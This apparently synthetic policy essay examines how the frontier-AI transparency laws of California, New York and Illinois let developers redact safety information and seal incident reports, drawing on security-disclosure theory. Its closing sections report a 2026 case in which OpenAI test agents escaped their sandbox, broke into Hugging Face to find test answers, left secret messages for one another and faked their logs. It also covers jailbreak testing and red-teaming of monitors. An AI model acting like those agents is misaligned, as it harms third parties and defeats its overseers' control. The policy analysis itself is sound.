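# How AI disclosure laws should treat safety information that could help attackers

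## What AI safety laws make public, and how some of it could help attackers

AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to tell outsiders how they keep those models safe. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law cover frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The large ones must publish a frontier AI framework, a document in which the company says how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, the legal category for the most serious failures. California allows 15 days for such a report, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

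These duties let outsiders check a company's safety claims, but some of the same information would help someone misuse a model or break into the systems around it. The three state laws therefore let companies redact passages from what they publish and keep incident reports out of public view.

### Three kinds of information

A red-team finding is a weakness that testers found by deliberately attacking an AI system, and the evidence for it. Often the weakness is a jailbreak, an input or technique that makes a model do what its guardrails should prevent. Guardrails are any measures that stop the system from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters or account monitoring. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain harmful requests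 to 18.65% when the testers rewrote the same requests with known jailbreaks. These figures are useful to buyers and legislators but give attackers very little help. The exact wording of the successful prompts would help attackers more. The testers withheld it, along with their templates, their code and the identity of the specific attacks within each category.

A guardrail specification describes what a guardrail blocks, how it works and where its thresholds lie. A company can safely say that a classifier, a second model that screens conversations, looks for requests about biological weapons. But publishing the score at which the classifier blocks a request would help an attacker stay just below it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves in general, from safeguards that catch particular violations. They argue that describing the training method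 will rarely expose a weakness, while describing a specific monitor or classifier could. MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, similarly published its automated judge's scoring rubric and error rates but withheld the decision thresholds, partly because developers could otherwise tune their models to the test.

Incident reports can tell the public what went wrong, how serious it was and how long the company took to stop it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a report of a model trying to copy itself out of the company's control, for instance, helps outsiders judge how often such risks materialise. A report could help attackers if it reveals the specific weakness that made the incident possible while that weakness remains unfixed in the company's own systems or in those of other companies.

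In all three cases, the same paragraph can contain both the useful fact and the dangerous one, so publishing or withholding the whole document is usually too crude.

### Who reads it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before the state passed SB 53, reduces transparency policy to deciding what to disclose and to whom. Disclosures have at least four audiences, which can use the same information in different ways.

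Attackers can read anything a company publishes, and the company cannot take it back. A regulator can read the full text and act on it. Other developers can check whether their own models share a flaw, but they are also competitors, and a detail such as how much computing power a company devotes to internal research would reveal its strategy to them. Vetted researchers can find what the company missed. David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their classifiers. The testers found jailbreaks, some of them universal, and the companies used the results to strengthen the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues report both episodes, which show that a company can get much of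 the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing anything first.

Restricted access also has drawbacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that full transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities might reveal hazardous information or gaps in safeguards if an evaluator misused or leaked them, and it recommends redacting whatever the results do not depend on. When outside evaluators report only in private, nobody else can judge the scope or quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to deal with serious concerns, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

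Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, with general insights shared widely and detailed scenarios shared with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for those who report early, since a developer that discloses a risk before it has a remedy could be sued. Company commitments to share information fell short of this in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on how firmly they commit to sharing specified information with peers and governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, and seven of the twelve scored 25% or less.

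### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a good military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and that its theft by the enemy should do no harm. Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key stays secret. Anyone may study the RSA encryption algorithm, and mathematicians have tried to break it for decades, but each user keeps a private key and can choose a new one if it leaks.

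Security engineers call the opposite approach "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) acknowledge in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding the design of a well-built system does make attackers' work harder. Hiding the design becomes a problem when it is the main defence, because the owners then feel safer than they are, and because designs that no outsider examines tend to stay weak.

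The principle doesn't fit AI guardrails well, since they have no obvious equivalent of the key. A company can replace a leaked password in a minute. It can also move a filter's threshold, but the filter will then block more legitimate users or miss more harmful ones. Changing how a model has been trained to refuse requests generally requires further training.

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to work out when secrecy does help. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it will not catch that person again, or anyone they have warned. Swire took three variables from the example: how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how much of that they share with other attackers.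 Secrecy protects best when all three are low, but in computer security they are usually high. At the time, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and a hacker could tell at once when they had found a gap and post it online.

The exception is surveillance, where secrecy remains useful because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it. Swire also argues that, over time, openness lets outsiders find flaws, gives the owner a reason to fix them, and makes the owner accountable for other things, such as obeying the law.

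Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) reframes the argument around how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four situations.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves nothing | Open source: publish |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell those who can use it for defence |

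Under this model, the case for secrecy differs between AI guardrails. Anyone can send a chatbot thousands of prompts, see which ones it refuses and tell others what worked, so a secret refusal rule is like a pit that many people have already walked around. Account monitoring is more like the camera. Users it flags may never learn what gave them away, so the company has a better case for not disclosing how the monitoring works.

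Aitel (2004), a security practitioner, complained in a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list that Swire's claims were untestable and that his model confused two meanings of "attack". People who look for flaws in software normally run a copy on their own machine and reset it as often as they like, so the number of attempts against a live target hardly matters. Aitel allowed one exception, for web applications that run on somebody else's computers. The same distinction applies to AI models. People can probe a downloaded open-weight model in private and without limit, but they have to test a hosted model on the company's servers, where the company can watch.

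Adam Shostack, another security specialist, raised a more practical difficulty in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, he wrote, and they make bad decisions if they guess too low. Swire agreed that this was often hard.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study, compared software flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and made attacks spread faster and to more of the possible targets, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. This suggests that secrecy mostly delays attacks. The delay is useful if somebody fixes the flaw in the meantime, which is why the software industry usually waits before publishing a flaw.

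### What carries over from software to AI

Hall and colleagues compared the two fields and found three security practices worth copying. Security engineers write down a threat model, which lists the attacks a system should withstand and those it will not. They also invite outsiders to look for flaws and have norms for telling the maker first and the public later, whereas many AI companies' terms of service still discourage that kind of research. Finally, they rely on institutions such as standards and certification to protect people who cannot judge the technology themselves and cannot realistically opt out of it. The advice on threat models is harder to follow than it looks, because a frank list of what a guardrail does not cover would help attackers as well as regulators.

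The analogy with security also fails in other ways. Security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data. Outsiders need that data for a full analysis, and the developer often cannot lawfully release it. It can also be unclear whom to warn. If a model has memorised personal records, the finder might owe notice to the developer, the owner of the data or the people in the records, and their interests may conflict. Full disclosure can also make an AI system less useful, because people start to game a measure once they know it decides an outcome. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel for this problem in security. They discuss deliberate misuse only briefly, comparing it with misuse of encrypted messaging, and call the parallel limited. Their argument therefore supports disclosing how AI systems work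 in general more strongly than it supports disclosing the details of a guardrail.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on arguments from software security, saying that bad actors would build their own anyway and that defenders needed something to study. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper about misuse, examines whether those arguments hold for AI. It considers whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, which it calls "counterfactual possession", and whether they have the skill to apply it. Publication is most helpful to people who could use a method but could not have discovered it. For defenders, the main issues are whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

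Software does well by this measure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete cure was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse is more like the locks. When criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing about research, code and models, not safety reports. They also deliberately left out benefits other than security, such as holding companies to account,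 which is a large part of why disclosure laws exist.

Later writers have kept the point about fixes but narrowed it. Maple and colleagues count "patchability" among the factors that should govern release, and single out open-weight models, which no one can patch centrally. Hall and colleagues, who lean towards openness, report a suggestion that AI should be grouped with biosecurity, a more secretive field, because flaws in AI are similarly hard to repair. The government tests of classifiers showed that hosted models can be at least partly repaired. The 2020 argument therefore looks strongest for open-weight models and for harms that exploit human habits, and weaker for a filter that a company can update on its own servers. None of these writers measured whether publishing a jailbreak led to more misuse, so the size of the effect in AI is still a matter of judgement.

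### A test for publication

The arguments so far suggest that a detail should be published if doing so would help prevent more harm than it would help cause. Publication can help prevent harm by prompting repairs, letting users take precautions, and putting pressure on a company that would otherwise do nothing. Only additional harm counts against publication, meaning harm done by people who would not otherwise have had the detail and who can use it before someone fixes the weakness.

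Whether a jailbreak prompt should be published depends on the circumstances. If it worked on a hosted model and the company has since blocked it, publishing it does little harm unless it also works elsewhere, and other developers can learn from it. If the company has not yet blocked it and only the testers know it, a short delay is better. A delay achieves less with an open-weight model, because there may be no fix to wait for. If the prompt for such a model already circulates on public forums, withholding it mainly keeps the model's users uninformed. If it does not, the testers can warn people about the general weakness and withhold the prompt itself, perhaps indefinitely.

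The benchmark's developers also had to decide what to publish, and they judged each item by its worst realistic harm because they treated publication as irreversible. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models. For child sexual exploitation, they now plan to release results for each model once they can attach reliable margins of error. The case for withholding these results had seemed equally clear, since such content has no lawful use, but child-safety experts advised the developers that publishing them would help the organisations that respond to this abuse.

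A test like this is only as good as the people who apply it. Swire expected companies with market power, and government agencies that face no competition, to hide more than is good for society. An AI developer may also find that the passage most useful to an attacker is the one that most embarrasses the company. Any rule that lets someone withhold safety information therefore has to settle six questions, and older secrecy regimes for infrastructure, aviation and chemical plants have settled them in very different ways:

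1. Who decides what to withhold?
2. What test must that person or body apply?
3. Who may see the full text?
4. Who can contest the decision, and where?
5. When does the secrecy end?
6. What does it cost to claim secrecy for something that does not need it?

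## California, New York and Illinois: companies redact and incident reports are sealed

California passed the first of the three state laws, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It follows the recommendations of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 lets companies redact their safety documents without an official's approval. New York and Illinois adopted most of California's wording, with a few important changes.

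### What companies must publish

The full text of the law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Each must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the measures it takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days.

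Companies must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

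A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and the transparency report needs only summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company can therefore comply without writing down a classifier's threshold or the wording of a jailbreak. If it leaves such details out of the draft, it has not redacted anything and does not have to justify the omission.

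### How redaction works in California

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Only the trade secrets ground protects a company from its competitors rather than the public from attackers. A passage may fit several grounds. For example, a description of a classifier could help a criminal evade it and a rival build a better one.

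The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This qualification is sensible, because a note saying that the company had removed the score above which it blocks questions about nerve agents would tell attackers that such a score exists and is worth looking for. But the company also judges how much it can safely explain. It could give "public safety" as its only justification, or even argue that marking the redaction would reveal too much.

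The company must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not let the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services (the state agency that receives incident reports) or anyone else demand to read it. The law also has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the text during an investigation or lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one.

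A company never has to restore a passage it has redacted, even if the passage describes a weakness that the company fixes a month later. It may delete the unredacted version after five years.

### Sealed incident reports

A critical safety incident report can be very short. California's reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Much of that would not help an attacker, but the law exempts the whole report from the California Public Records Act, so a requester has no right to see even the date.

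The same exemption covers whistleblowers' reports and the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to the state, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have let the public see more of those assessments. Legislators changed this, along with several other provisions, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

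Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Other AI developers are not on the list of recipients. If an incident came from a weakness that several companies' models share, the other companies, which are best placed to fix their own models, may learn nothing from the report unless the company that had the incident tells them.

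California's constitution gives the public a right of access to officials' writings, so the legislature had to explain why it was limiting that right. In section 6 of the act, it said that publishing parts of the reports might endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some passages permanently and others temporarily. But the response to an incident is usually over within days or months, and the exemption never ends. The legislature also didn't explain why the harmless parts of a report need the same protection as the dangerous ones.

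The state will produce a yearly summary instead of releasing the reports. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary may contain little information, because few companies train frontier models and three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already been harmed or that a catastrophic risk has materialized. If there is only one incident in a year, it cannot be aggregated with others, and a description precise enough to be useful could easily identify the company.

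### New York drops a right of access

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature passed one version in 2025, then replaced the whole text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The new text's redaction clause matches California's almost word for word, including the five-year period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final rules, describes the same arrangement.

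Under the 2025 version of New York's law, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the unredacted safety protocol, according to *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025). The replacement clause contains no such right and no way to contest a redaction. New York is still stronger than California in one respect, because its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. That could give officials a basis for objecting to a framework that avoids redactions by being vague.

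In New York, developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers any copy that the office sends to another government body, so a journalist whom the office turns away can't get the report from a different state agency. New York's exemption can't bind federal agencies, so a copy sent to one would come under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and has its own exemption for trade secrets.

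New York officials have more freedom than California officials to share reports with each other. They may share summaries of internal-use risk assessments, which are not on California's list of transferable reports, and they "may consider" the risks to secrecy, while California officials must "strongly consider" them. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028. It must include anonymized figures and whatever else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could contain lessons that would not show up in a count of incidents.

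The Department of Financial Services can also make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It might use this power to ask for unredacted frameworks. Its authority to make a company publish a redacted passage is much more doubtful, because the statute permits the redaction.

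### Illinois adds an auditor

The final text of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also copies California's redaction clause, but from January 1, 2028 it requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, restrict notes and copying, and demand confidentiality.

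The sponsors of California's SB 53 dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and MultiState reports that New York also removed one from its bill.

The Illinois audit covers the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who thinks a redaction was unnecessary can report it as a deviation from the law, if it is material. But the auditor can't order the company to publish the passage, and the company also redacts the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they can see less than the private auditor, whom the company chooses and pays.

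The act exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report that officials hold, although no clause entitles them to one. Perhaps the drafters expected officials to sometimes obtain the full report through an investigation. The act also exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments, the auditor's working papers and whistleblowers' reports, though it cites the wrong section for the whistleblowers' reports.

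| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary deadline for incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who receives them** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **First yearly report** | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| **Who has an express right to the unredacted framework** | Nobody | Nobody | The yearly auditor |
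| **Official procedure for contesting a redaction** | None | None | None |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Could a false justification break the law?

All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. Suppose a company redacts a paragraph about a safeguard that failed a test and says that publishing it would help attackers, when its real reason is to avoid embarrassment. That explanation is arguably a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the ban could cover it. It would be harder to apply the ban to a false claim of trade secrecy, because that is mainly a statement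 about commercial value.

The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's legislators added this exception while narrowing the bill. An attorney general would have to show that the company didn't believe its justification or that the justification was unreasonable.

An easier route may be to treat an unnecessary redaction as a failure to publish a compliant document, which the laws penalise when the developer is large. The laws permit only necessary redactions, so a framework with an unnecessary one is arguably not compliant, whatever the company believed when it made the redaction. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not this failure. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists both kinds of violation in its account of how New York will enforce its act.

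In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A large frontier developer by definition has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million.

The bigger obstacle is detecting an improper redaction, because an attorney general who reads a published framework sees only the gap and the company's explanation. Any further information would most likely come from an employee. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law, which would include making an improper redaction. California's protection doesn't cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers.

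Companies have some reason to be careful about what they redact. The law firm ZwillGen advised developers not to redact so much that their disclosures lose their value, and warned that misleading disclosures could now bring civil liability.

### Hattingh's objection to untested trade secrets

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets that the law should protect. But in September 2025 he objected that the draft state bills let companies redact information as trade secrets without any test of whether the claim is genuine or whether the public needs the information anyway. His objection is stronger against New York's final text, which no longer contains the right of access he considered a weak safeguard.

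Almost any information can be a trade secret if it is secret, its owner treats it as secret, and it is commercially valuable because others don't know it. In an AI company, this could include training data, the amount of computing power, business strategy and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability might qualify. Companies in other industries have claimed that fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workplace diversity data are trade secrets.

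Some genuine trade secrets are also important to safety. Hattingh imagines a company that invents a cheap new way to test for dangerous capabilities, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The company could redact the whole procedure and comply fully with the law, but readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Other trade secret claims will be doubtful, and courts often decide them only when the parties litigate. Until then, a company with other motives for secrecy can redact information if its claim is arguable.

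He proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest override, which would require disclosure of protected information when the public's interest in it outweighs the reason for secrecy. A company could not cite trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still redact that information on another ground, such as public safety, and legislators could explicitly exempt model weights.

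The other is a procedure for testing redactions. The developer would submit its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general, who would be allowed or required to check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer would get a hearing and a chance to suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish a revised document. Federal law on hazardous chemicals already lets officials challenge trade secret claims and members of the public petition for a challenge. Several states do something similar for fracking.

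The procedure would need to cover every ground for redaction. If officials could test only trade secret claims, a company that expected to lose could justify the redaction on public safety or cybersecurity grounds instead. Outsiders also find those claims hardest to judge, because the evidence for them is the dangerous detail itself.

### Why the timing matters: Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

Trade secrets count as property in American law, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. A law that forces a company to publish a trade secret destroys the secret's value and may amount to a taking. The answer depends largely on whether the company had what the courts call a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the information would stay secret.

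The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides under assurances of secrecy, and a later law allowed the agency to disclose such data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the earlier data would take Monsanto's property, because the assurances had given the company a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Disclosing data submitted after the law changed would not, because Monsanto no longer had that assurance.

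In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and invalidated a state law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, although no official had promised Philip Morris secrecy. The court inferred an expectation of secrecy from a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients private.

Hattingh therefore wanted states to include an override in their AI laws from the start, so that companies could not claim to have relied on laws without one. All three states instead enacted laws that expressly permit trade secret redactions and make no exception for safety. The longer those laws stay in force, the easier it becomes for a company to argue that it invested expecting them to last.

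The takings argument is probably only a limited obstacle to an override. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after the rules changed, so a state could apply a new override to future frameworks. The harder cases would involve secrets that a company developed under the old rules and has to describe under the new ones, where the tobacco ruling would support the company. A state could also pay compensation, or make disclosure a condition of some benefit, such as legal protection. The takings argument also mainly concerns publication. A secret should keep its commercial value if an official reads it in confidence, so a right of inspection carries much less legal risk for a state than an override does.

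### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have good arguments for deciding what to redact themselves. They know which weaknesses remain open, how a monitoring system fits together and what an attacker could infer from a sentence that looks harmless. An official would mostly rely on the developer's own account. Withholding too much is also easier to correct than publishing too much, because officials can order publication later but nobody can withdraw a passage that has helped an attacker. And if the state held unredacted copies of every framework, a thief could target one government office instead of several well-defended companies.

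Companies also have a real commercial interest in redacting. A company that spends heavily on a better test or filter may lose its advantage if rivals can read how it works, and may then invest less in the next one. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose vulnerabilities as well as trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, objects even to justifying redactions. In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), it argues that states would do better not to require disclosure of confidential information at all. CCIA doesn't explain its objection, but a justification can itself point to the weak spot, as California's legislators conceded when they qualified the duty to explain redactions.

 

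Official scrutiny could also make companies less candid. Companies choose how much to put in a framework, and if they expect officials to second-guess their redactions, they can write vaguer documents with nothing to redact. Both the public and the state would then learn less. Transparency reports are due by the day a model is released, so requiring officials to clear every redaction first would also delay releases, including those that fix safety problems.

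These arguments support letting the company redact first more than they support making its redactions final. Under Hattingh's procedure, the company would still redact first, and officials could review the result after publication, which avoids the delay. Having officials read the text on the company's premises, a condition Illinois lets companies impose on auditors, would reduce the risk of theft. Officials could also hire technical experts and leave a passage redacted whenever they were unsure.

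Getting companies to be candid in their frameworks is harder, and reviewing redactions doesn't solve that problem. It requires a rule on how much detail a framework must contain. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" is a start, but it is vague.

### Pressure to change California's law

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says California must still decide on the level of detail and how to triage information about incidents as it puts SB 53 into practice. The report describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

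Companies' redactions mostly go unverified. Anthropic has let METR check the redactions in its risk reports, but SB 53 doesn't require any company to allow outside checks.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The month before, OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November California proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. If those monitors are allowed to read unredacted documents and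 tell the state what they find, California would gain a check on redactions that even Illinois's auditors do not fully provide.

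## The Hugging Face breach: what incident reporting laws revealed

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when AI agents left an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) SB 53 had been in force for six months, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. The public learned about it mainly because the two companies chose to disclose it.

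### How the breach became public

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's systems over a weekend and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and did not yet know whose model powered the agent or whether the intruder had accessed customers' data.

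Five days later, in a post on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It explained that it had been testing how well several models, including an unreleased one, could hack with some of the usual guardrails switched off. The models found a way onto the internet and then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. No human had told them to do this. On August 26, OpenAI published the technical report it had promised, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, released the results of their own investigation the same day.

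The accounts still differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A forum post, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, relays a third version, in which the FBI called first. A mandatory report could at least have recorded one version in July, but California's reporting form has no question about how or when a company discovered an incident.

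Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Why the breach may not have counted

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against the definition's four categories.

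Three of them require actual harm. One applies when someone steals or tampers with model weights and this leads to death or injury, and another when loss of control over a model does. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of the three applies.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

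In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone or simply used every means available to solve the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and did not intend its models to attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them.

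They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since a breach with no injuries is far from mass casualties. There is a reasonable argument that the breach did meet it, because the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. But the law doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as material, and the developer makes the first judgement.

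Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. The timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. They argue that a company has to know whether its model was deceptive and dangerous before it has any duty to report, although reports are supposed to help people find that out. They would base the duty on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public knows about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, and security failures would all be good candidates for reporting.

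The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every security breach to the state. That limit is sensible because ordinary break-ins are common, but it is a weak reason to exclude an incident that the company responsible called unprecedented.

### What a state report would have contained

If OpenAI had decided that the breach qualified, it could have completed the four fields on California's form by giving the date, saying that its models had deceived it, describing the break-in in a few sentences and confirming that the incident involved internal use of a model. Its voluntary post on July 21 contained far more information.

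The post also came sooner than the law would have required. OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on July 20, so California's 15-day limit would have expired on August 4. Even under New York's 72-hour rule, OpenAI could have waited until July 23.

The state would have kept the report sealed, so the public would have seen at most a trace of the breach in the anonymized yearly summary.

Requiring OpenAI to report this incident would have given the state little information beyond what the company published on its website. A reporting duty matters more for incidents that a company would rather not disclose. When KQED covered the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may have kept them private.

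### Withheld details: danger and embarrassment

Both companies had good reasons for some of what they held back. Hugging Face waited to describe the weaknesses the intruder had used until it had fixed them and replaced the affected credentials. OpenAI did not at first name the outside software in which its models had found a previously unknown flaw, because it was still working with the vendor on a fix. It named the product a week later.

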